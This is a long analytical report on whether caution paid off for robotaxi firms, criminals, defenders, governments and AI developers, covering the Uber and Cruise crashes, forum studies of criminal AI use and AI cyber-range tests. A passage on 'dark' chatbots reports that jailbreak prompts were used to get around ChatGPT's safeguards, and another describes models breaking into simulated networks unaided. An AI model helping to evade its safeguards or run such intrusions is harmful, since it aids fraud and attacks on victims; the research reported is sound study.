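Braking at 0.71 g for 1.2 seconds would have taken about 19 mph off the car's speed (0.71 × 9.81 × 1.2 ≈ 8.4 metres per second), if the brakes had acted instantly. Uber had a reason for the delay, since unfinished software raises many false alarms and sudden braking is dangerous too. But the Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar and left Volvo's system on.

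The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had gone from two people in each car to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointed at its operators, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The NTSB's chairman said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

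Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's right to test eight days after the crash. Nine months later, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The crash was only one reason for Uber's exit, which came 33 months later. Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending about $500 million a year and that investors had been pressing Uber to reconsider. Waymo had also sued Uber, and the industry had found that driverless cars would take longer than expected. Uber handed over the unit and invested $400 million in Aurora, a start-up, in return for a 26% stake. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion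 a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, was at first ahead of Waymo in San Francisco. It began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022. Waymo couldn't do so until August 2023, when California authorised both companies to run paid driverless services around the clock. At its height, Cruise also operated in Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*).

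On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over, so it drove another 20 feet with the woman underneath. Luu, a programmer who published notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise, writes that the car could have gone up to 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning on her leg and the software took the difference in wheel speeds for a faulty sensor.

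By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and the company was due to brief several government agencies. It planned to show them a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California DMV (2023) maintained that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned what happened next from another agency. According to Cruise, which published Quinn Emanuel's findings, the firm found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators.

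That afternoon, Cruise sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, a written account of the crash that left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the crash, didn't correct it. A bad connection can't explain these omissions, but Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which counts against a deliberate cover-up. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

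The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as its main grounds that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its cars across the country, and its chief executive left. In December 2024 GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxis, saying they would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM didn't mention the crash, but Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo expanded, which must have made it harder to compete.

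Cruise is a less clear case of recklessness than Uber. It had the same permits as Waymo, and another driver started the crash, which was Cruise's first to injure a pedestrian in over five million miles. Apart from the omissions, the strongest evidence against Cruise is that its safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet the day after the crash, and its chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

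### Waymo's expansion

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By 2017 it was testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads near Phoenix, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. In Austin and Atlanta, customers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which no longer builds its own.

Waymo usually opens a new city to the public in stages. In Dallas it began in February 2026 with people from an interest list and carried nearly 150,000 of them before opening to everyone on 4 August (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It planned to test driverless cars on the freeways before taking passengers on them. The stages are getting shorter. San Diego's first public riders got access at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Waymo opened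 the city to everyone on 14 October. Later that month, within a single week, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo passed 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city, which add up to more than 3,600 cars. Nearly half the miles carry no passenger, so it is unclear whether the service makes money.

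### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

The most detailed comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo's own researchers led the work. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and the mileage from Waymo. For the human rate they used police records and traffic counts, limited to the same areas and the same types of road and vehicle. The reduction is then

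1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles).

Up to January 2025, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. It also had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Waymo employees and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and about 26 injury claims over the same distance.

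Waymo took part in both studies, so independent replication would be better. But the differences are too large for a modest bias to explain. Even if the benchmark overstated the human rate of serious crashes by a factor of two, Waymo's rate would still be 70% below the true human rate (0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.30). Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

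Waymo has had failures too. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day. Waymo kept its permits, but the injury was also far less serious than in the Cruise case.

### Tesla's different approach

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Tesla's approach is cheaper and could spread faster if it works. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and it later removed the employee from some cars. In July 2026 Tesla claimed over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with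 ‘zero notable incidents’*).

This distance is much too short to prove anything. Crashes injure about 2.4 million Americans a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 0.75 people per million miles. At that rate, 380,000 miles would produce about 0.3 injuries, so an average human driver would probably have injured nobody either.

Since then Tesla has launched the Cybercab, a car designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the two months after its service started. They were less serious than the count suggests. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a human driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than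 Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critic's newsletter, finds that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than the miles driven, but the numbers are small and few people would report bumping into something at 5 mph.

It isn't clear that Tesla is reckless by the standard of its peers. In Detroit in November, it was testing about two dozen Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels and human drivers, while Waymo was already testing there with the front seats empty, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. Waymo has so far kept its lead despite Tesla's gamble on cameras, but Tesla hasn't yet had a crash like Uber's or Cruise's.

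### Did caution win?

Caution probably helped Waymo, but its early start may also explain its success. It began four years before Cruise and six before Uber's self-driving unit, and it was often the first to take the human driver out of the car. A company that is ahead has time to be careful. Uber and Cruise were trying to catch up, which may be part of why they took more risks.

Money is a weaker explanation. Waymo had the backing of Alphabet, Google's parent, and raised another $2.25 billion in 2020, mostly from outsiders, but Cruise had GM's backing. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of under $500 million. GM could pay for years of development but wasn't willing to continue indefinitely.

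Firms without a scandal also failed. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, never had a crash like Uber's but closed in 2022. Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck start-up that put a lot of work into safety, closed in 2020. Its founder complained that investors didn't reward safety work because they couldn't see it.

Waymo's caution also put it behind Cruise before it helped. Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco for 14 months before Waymo could. If the pedestrian had been standing somewhere else on 2 October 2023, Cruise might have kept that lead longer, but with many more cars on the road it would probably have had a serious accident eventually.

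### Why recklessness was expensive here

Cruise was hurt by losing its permission to operate, not by its fines, because a robotaxi company has nothing to sell without that permission. Besides the $500,000, it paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The total, about $2.1 million, is trivial beside its losses of $10 billion. Binance paid far more, $4.3 billion, and remained the largest crypto exchange.

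Regulators could withdraw permission quickly because the harm was easy to see and trace. A robotaxi crash leaves an injured person in the street and a car that carries its owner's name and has recorded the crash. By contrast, a stolen card number may come from any of a hundred shops, and all taxpayers share the losses from a fraudulent loan. Arizona acted after eight days and California after 22, while American authorities took more than six years to get a guilty plea from Binance. The DMV can also suspend a permit before a hearing, so a company can't keep operating while it contests the suspension.

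Even this kind of harm can be partly hidden, as the Cruise case shows. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had watched the full video without technical trouble on 3 October and asked about the dragging, so Cruise could hardly have kept it quiet for long. If there had been only one regulator and no other witnesses, the dragging might have taken much longer to come out.

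The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, as KQED reported, and Waymo kept operating in the same city. If California had suspended every robotaxi service, Waymo would have suffered for Cruise's mistakes, and its caution would have gained it much less.

Uber faced no penalty for taking risks until one of its test cars killed somebody. By then its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, with only one operator in each car in the later months, and Arizona had not asked for a safety plan. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, Arizona still had no process for requiring one, and the NTSB recommended that the state do so before allowing tests.

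## Criminals, defenders and governments as users of AI, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could use it that day for free, whereas a robotaxi company needs cars and a permit before it can start. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, therefore looks like an ideal case for Schneier's argument. A fraudster could start using it at once, while a police force or a ministry would first have to write a policy and find a budget.

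Criminals started using AI early, but so did everyone else, and for the first three years the criminals who discussed their use in public gained surprisingly little from it.

### What criminals told each other about AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched this collection for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from instructions in ordinary language). They kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

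A program sorted these threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, so that the researchers could follow how interest changed. They also read 3,203 threads closely: 300 they picked at random, 300 they picked from across the topics, and 2,603 a language model picked because they seemed to be about AI-written code. The first two samples showed that coding wasn't the main criminal use of AI, although the model's selection alone would have suggested that it was.

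Forum members mainly used AI for high-volume schemes that earned a little money from each item. They filled blogs with AI text to earn advertising revenue, generated e-books to sell, ran social media bots, and produced messages and pictures for romance scams. These schemes had depended on automation long before ChatGPT, so content that took less effort to produce suited them well. But bloggers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their readers, and romance scammers complained that some of their usual victims now talked to chatbots instead. Many responded by producing even more content. Most methods still required hours of copying, pasting and editing.

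Technical crime changed much less. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a model built in. People who could already program saved some time on routine code. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed. In the terms of the "Silicon den" framework, AI was lowering a barrier to entry, but that barrier hadn't kept many people out because the forums already supplied beginners with ready-made attack scripts.

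Sellers also advertised "dark" chatbots such as WormGPT, supposedly built for crime. People who said they had developed one of these products later admitted that anyone could get the same results with prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards. By late 2024, users complained that such prompts, known as jailbreaks, had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of the AI industry, but they concluded that its safeguards were working. A determined person can get round a safeguard once, but having to do so every week raises a business's costs. The researchers were more worried about harassment than hacking. In 2023 one forum member was already selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each.

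The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. Nearly half of these came from the last seven months, so talk about AI was apparently growing fast. From January, many forum members began using Claude for coding, at about the same time as ordinary software companies did. Some also used agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, for dull administrative work and for running bots.

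Few criminals seemed to be getting rich. Some announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software services fell, and some fraudsters topped up their income with low-paid manual work. Others sold fake access to Claude to other criminals.

Forum criminals had no waiting period, but they adopted the important tools alongside legitimate businesses and ran into the same problems with them, which isn't what Schneier's first step predicts. This fits Collier and Clayton's earlier view that criminals mostly reuse what others have made cheap and simple. Collier worked on both studies, so they aren't entirely independent.

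### How AI spread through a fraud forum

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at how far AI had spread among people with different jobs in the fraud business. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, an English-language forum on the Tor network that works much like Reddit. The posts and comments date from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud and counted mentions of 32 AI-related terms.

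| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 14 | 668 |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 6 | 90 |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 58 | 228 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 5 | 25 |
| Exploiting banks | 6,467 | 0 | 3 |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 0 | 5 |

Only 0.3% of all posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from the hacking community. The community for exploiting banks first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first mentioned it 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that police could get early warning of what fraudsters will do by watching the hacking community, and they offer the two delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning they would get.

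Three mentions in the bank community and five in the laundering community are very little evidence. If the three had fallen at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, the chance that all of them would come after month 18 would be (20/38)³, or about 15%, so this delay could easily be luck. The chance that all five mentions in the laundering community would fall in the last 11 months is (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2%. That delay seems less likely to be luck, unless the five mentions came from only one or two conversations. AI talk was also growing over the period, which makes a late first mention more likely.

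The launderers had surely heard of ChatGPT, since 985 accounts posted in both the hacking and the laundering communities, slightly more than the 895 expected by chance. Early chatbots may have had little to offer someone who needed to move stolen money, or launderers may have been careful not to discuss their methods.

### What victims reported

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints from victims, with losses of $893 million. The complaints were 2.2% of those the FBI's internet crime centre received that year, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

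The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. The mix of crimes could account for the whole difference, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer earns. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. Victims of investment scams lose about $118,500 on average, with or without AI.

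AI also had a small part in business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the AI-related losses at just over $30 million, about 1% of the $3 billion that businesses lost this way. That share is smaller than one might expect, given that these frauds depend on convincing writing, which language models are good at.

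The count could be wrong in either direction. The FBI said it might be too low, and a victim often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. But the count covers complaints that referred to AI, so it may include some in which AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as a fake fund that claimed to use AI to trade. The FBI hadn't published such a count before, so it can't be compared with earlier years.

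The Consumer Federation of America gives a much larger figure, estimating that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation started from the FBI's data and put the true cost of all online crime at about 7.1 times the reported losses. Multiplying $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the larger figure is apparently the same count, adjusted for victims who don't report.

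### What forum posts cannot show

Cryptocurrency investment scams, the largest category of loss in the FBI's figures at $7.2 billion, are mostly the work of organised gangs in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These gangs have their own managers and don't need to ask for advice on forums. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data also leave out invitation-only groups and the larger criminal organisations. They found almost no first-hand discussion of using faked voices or video against companies, and they suspect that criminals who are more professional do this out of sight.

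How much people discuss a method is also an unreliable measure of how much they use it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think it declined because the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed to discuss them, not because the methods had failed. People with a profitable new method also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

The researchers reply that a method that worked would have produced a market on the forums, with sellers, guides and customer support. This happened with earlier tools, such as the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, so the argument has some force. It is weaker for AI, because a criminal market need not form if legitimate products meet the same need. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others told them to use the ordinary products of AI companies.

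The most serious limitation now is that the forum data stop in July 2026, and models have become far more capable at hacking since then. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, the newer one at a median cost of $168. In April, the institute had only just seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time.

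The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal using the public versions would have to get past.

Still, the price changes Herley's calculation of when an attack is worth running. If a break-in costs $168, one ransom at Coveware's latest median of $400,000 would pay for about 2,400 attempts. The hard part would then be what follows, such as negotiating with victims and laundering the money. The forum researchers' advice in 2026, "Don't panic", was reasonable for the people and tools they had studied. It may not apply to a well-organised gang that obtains a model like these without its safeguards.

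### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

The same ability helps defenders, who can run a model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds. More than 100,000 software flaws were added to the public record between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

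Repair is much slower. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed 4.3% of them. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some of the reports were also presumably recent, which would have left maintainers little time to act on them.

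Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs shows why repair matters so much. The attacker finds about one bug a year and the defender about 10,000. If AI makes both a thousand times faster, the attacker finds about 1,000 a year, and the defender finds all but about 45 of the million. If the defender repairs every bug it finds before the attacker can use it, the attacker has almost nothing left. If the defender repairs only 4.3% of them, about 957 of the attacker's 1,000 bugs will still work.

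Better AI could favour defenders in the long run, as Schneier predicted in May 2026, but only if flaws are fixed as fast as they are found. Until then, an attacker with a similar model can probably find any flaw that a defender has found but not fixed.

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting a larger share of the flaws so far. VulnCheck found that the share had stayed near 1.4%. But the total number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, to at least 1,400 so far in 2026. The figure doesn't show whether the attackers used AI, and some of the newest flaws may still be exploited later.

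Caution is only one of several causes of the delay in repair. A model can produce a report in minutes, but a person then has to check that the flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Testing a repair before release is sensible caution, since a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. But most of the delay probably comes from a shortage of people. Much of the world's shared software depends on a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, who can't hire staff when thousands of reports arrive.

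Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. Microsoft is hardly less cautious than the volunteers who maintain software, so its speed suggests that money and staff are the main constraint on fixing flaws. Even a prompt fix protects only those who install it, and many Windows users hadn't done so when the Conficker worm arrived.

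### The argument that slow governments are dangerous

Governments use AI as well as regulate it. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US federal government's slow adoption of AI is itself a danger, for three reasons.

The first reason is that officials may be unable to oversee companies that use much better tools than they have. They may need AI to test new models, monitor AI agents, and respond to fast-moving attacks or crises. The second is that power would move to whoever does use AI, which could be companies or one part of the government, such as the military, at the expense of the rest. The third is that a government that waits may have to rush later. After a security disaster, for example, an agency might buy powerful systems in a hurry, with little time to test them, few experts of its own, and fewer suppliers to choose from.

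Forethought also expects the gap to grow, because if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that is always two years behind will have a widening gap in capability. Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The agency is 3 units behind in year two (4 against 1) and 12 units behind in year four (16 against 4). But the newest tools are four times as capable as the agency's in both years. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters. For detecting a cyberattack, it might well be the ratio.

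The data behind the argument are limited, and all of them predate the models that now do a working day's programming by themselves. Private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public employers' to involve AI, and public-sector workers reported using AI less than most Americans did. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Job advertisements measure the hiring of specialists better than they measure everyday use, and the count of disclosed uses can rise because agencies report them more fully.

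The argument has other weaknesses. A government that relies on AI products may become reluctant to restrict the companies that sell them. Forethought itself worries that Microsoft already has this kind of advantage in Washington. Lack of will may also be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill, because an agency with excellent tools still can't enforce a safety law that the legislature hasn't passed. A more capable government also doesn't always use its abilities well. The claim that gradual adoption is safer than a late rush is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than evidence from past technologies.

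A government with no AI experts of its own would depend even more on its suppliers, so the worry about dependence is also a good reason to hire people who understand AI and can test it. It is a weaker reason to buy AI for every office, and an agency could hire the experts without rushing to buy.

### How far behind are public bodies?

AI use is also spreading quickly among workers and firms in general. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in January and February 2026. The average for six European countries was 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Among European Union firms with at least ten employees, the share using some form of AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Early leaders tended to pull further ahead, as Forethought predicted for governments and companies.

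However, these surveys can't show how far behind public bodies or banks are. The European survey of firms leaves out public services, and its 2025 results also leave out the financial sector. The American survey covers employers outside farming, but the published results compare countries rather than public and private employers.

Comparing a government's own figure for AI use with a separate survey of companies is risky, because the answers depend heavily on the question. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau found that 17% of American firms used AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that the European questionnaire would have produced about 34%, and they cite a survey of senior executives that found 78%. A ministry that reported 30% could look well ahead of business or far behind it, depending on the survey used for comparison.

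Institutions that adopt AI late probably lose only a modest amount at first. In early 2026, American workers' own estimates of the time AI saved them averaged 2.3% of working hours, or about 55 minutes in a 40-hour week, counting workers who never use it. An office that banned AI would lose roughly that much per employee, though better models could raise the figure. But Forethought's case depends on what governments will need later, not on the time they are losing now.

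### Caution or procurement?

Most of the reasons Forethought gives for the delay are obstacles that slow agencies down without protecting the public from faulty AI systems. Agencies can't match private salaries for technical staff. Their computer systems are old and don't work together, and much of their data isn't digital. Purchasing is slow, partly because the paperwork has to withstand legal challenges from losing bidders.

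Security and privacy rules are closer to true caution. A tax office that keeps its records out of a commercial chatbot protects the people in those records. Officials' reluctance to try new things is harder to classify. It is cautious in a sense, but it protects the officials themselves, who get little reward if something new works and may be blamed if it fails.

Employers can do something about this fairly cheaply. In surveys by Bick and colleagues, workers used AI much more when their employer encouraged it and supplied the tools, but training made no clear difference. Differences in encouragement and in the mix of jobs and firms statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap in use between the United States and Europe. This is only a correlation, and some employers may withhold encouragement because they have good reason to worry about leaks. But if the pattern holds in government too,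 managers are choosing a good part of the delay and could reverse that choice without weakening any safety rule.

One way to tell caution from slowness is to look at which uses of AI are delayed. A cautious government would quickly approve harmless uses, such as summarising public documents, and take its time over uses that could kill people or deprive them of benefits. The American pattern was nearly the reverse. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts by the time Forethought wrote, although it had historically accounted for less than half of federal spending on information technology. Civilian agencies, where many uses carry far less risk, were the slowest. Caution would not explain this pattern, but slowness would, because the military has more money and technical staff.

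Governments could cut much of the delay in adopting AI without any loss of safety. Forethought recommends letting agencies rely on security approvals that other agencies have already completed, and requiring long reviews only for high-risk uses. Agencies could then adopt harmless tools sooner and would have more staff time to test dangerous ones.

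## AI developers: does holding back cost the lead?

An AI developer that holds back may lose customers, researchers and its technical lead, whereas a government office that adopts AI late can still buy a good model next year. Several developers have nevertheless delayed a strong model or limited who could use it, and their later positions give some idea of how much ground they lost as a result.

### Google and LaMDA

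In May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation. Google let only a limited number of people try the model. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether this had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* adds that Google worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo reported that executives feared such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

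Google probably also had a commercial reason to hold back. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for ads. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* cites a Morgan Stanley analyst on the fear that language models would take market share from Google.

The worry about errors was justified. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot, Bard, with an answer that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. That loss came from hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. At a staff meeting a few weeks later, an employee asked why the first big use of such models should be search, which is about finding true information. A manager answered that "Bard is not search", then conceded that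 Google couldn't stop people from using it for search, according to Fortune (2023). Bard opened to the public on 21 March.

Google also lost staff by holding back. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built a forerunner of LaMDA, left in 2021 after executives refused to release it. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back, according to the Wall Street Journal.

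Google has been slow to catch up in users. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users of Gemini, Bard's successor. Gemini's weekly count could not have been higher than its monthly one, so ChatGPT was still clearly ahead nearly three years after its launch. But Google's search revenue kept growing, from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024.

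### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it, for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work. NDTV reports that he also worried an early release would push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision to hold back "very commercially expensive".

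Amodei said this in February 2026, nine months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for restraint was valuable. But the company had given much the same account in March 2023, when it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it.

Other factors may have made the decision easier. Anthropic was about a year old, had few customers, and might have struggled to pay for the computers needed to run a popular free chatbot. Its largest investor was Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, which had put in about $500 million and collapsed the month ChatGPT came out.

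The delay didn't prevent the race. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, even an unreleased model can put pressure on competitors.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model held back | LaMDA, announced May 2021 | Claude, trained spring 2022 |
| Public chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
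| Time after ChatGPT | 16 weeks | 15 weeks |
| First led Chatbot Arena | August 2024 | March 2024 |
| Rank in November 2026 | Third | First |

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Anthropic reached the top 16 months after ChatGPT's release and Google reached it after 20. The November ranks come from Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines many benchmarks into one index. These ranks can change within weeks, since another Google model was first on 28 October.

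Anthropic also recovered commercially. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business spending on access to language models, while OpenAI had 25%, down from half in 2023. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some suspicion. But public investors later valued the company highly too. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

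The early delay didn't stop Anthropic from succeeding, but the company held back only one model, for less than a year, when few people had heard of such products. It has competed hard since then, so its success doesn't show that a company could stay cautious indefinitely and still lead.

### How soon did rivals match Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company's 244-page description of the model was the first it had published for a model it wasn't selling. The programmer Willison (2026) supported restricting access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos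 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but expected other models to have similar abilities before long.

On 30 April, 23 days after Claude Mythos was announced, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level in cyber attack tests. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026). If a rival can catch up in three weeks, a company that restricts its model appears to lose sales while protecting people only briefly.

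Two weeks later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5. It completed the first simulated network in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unbeaten network in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

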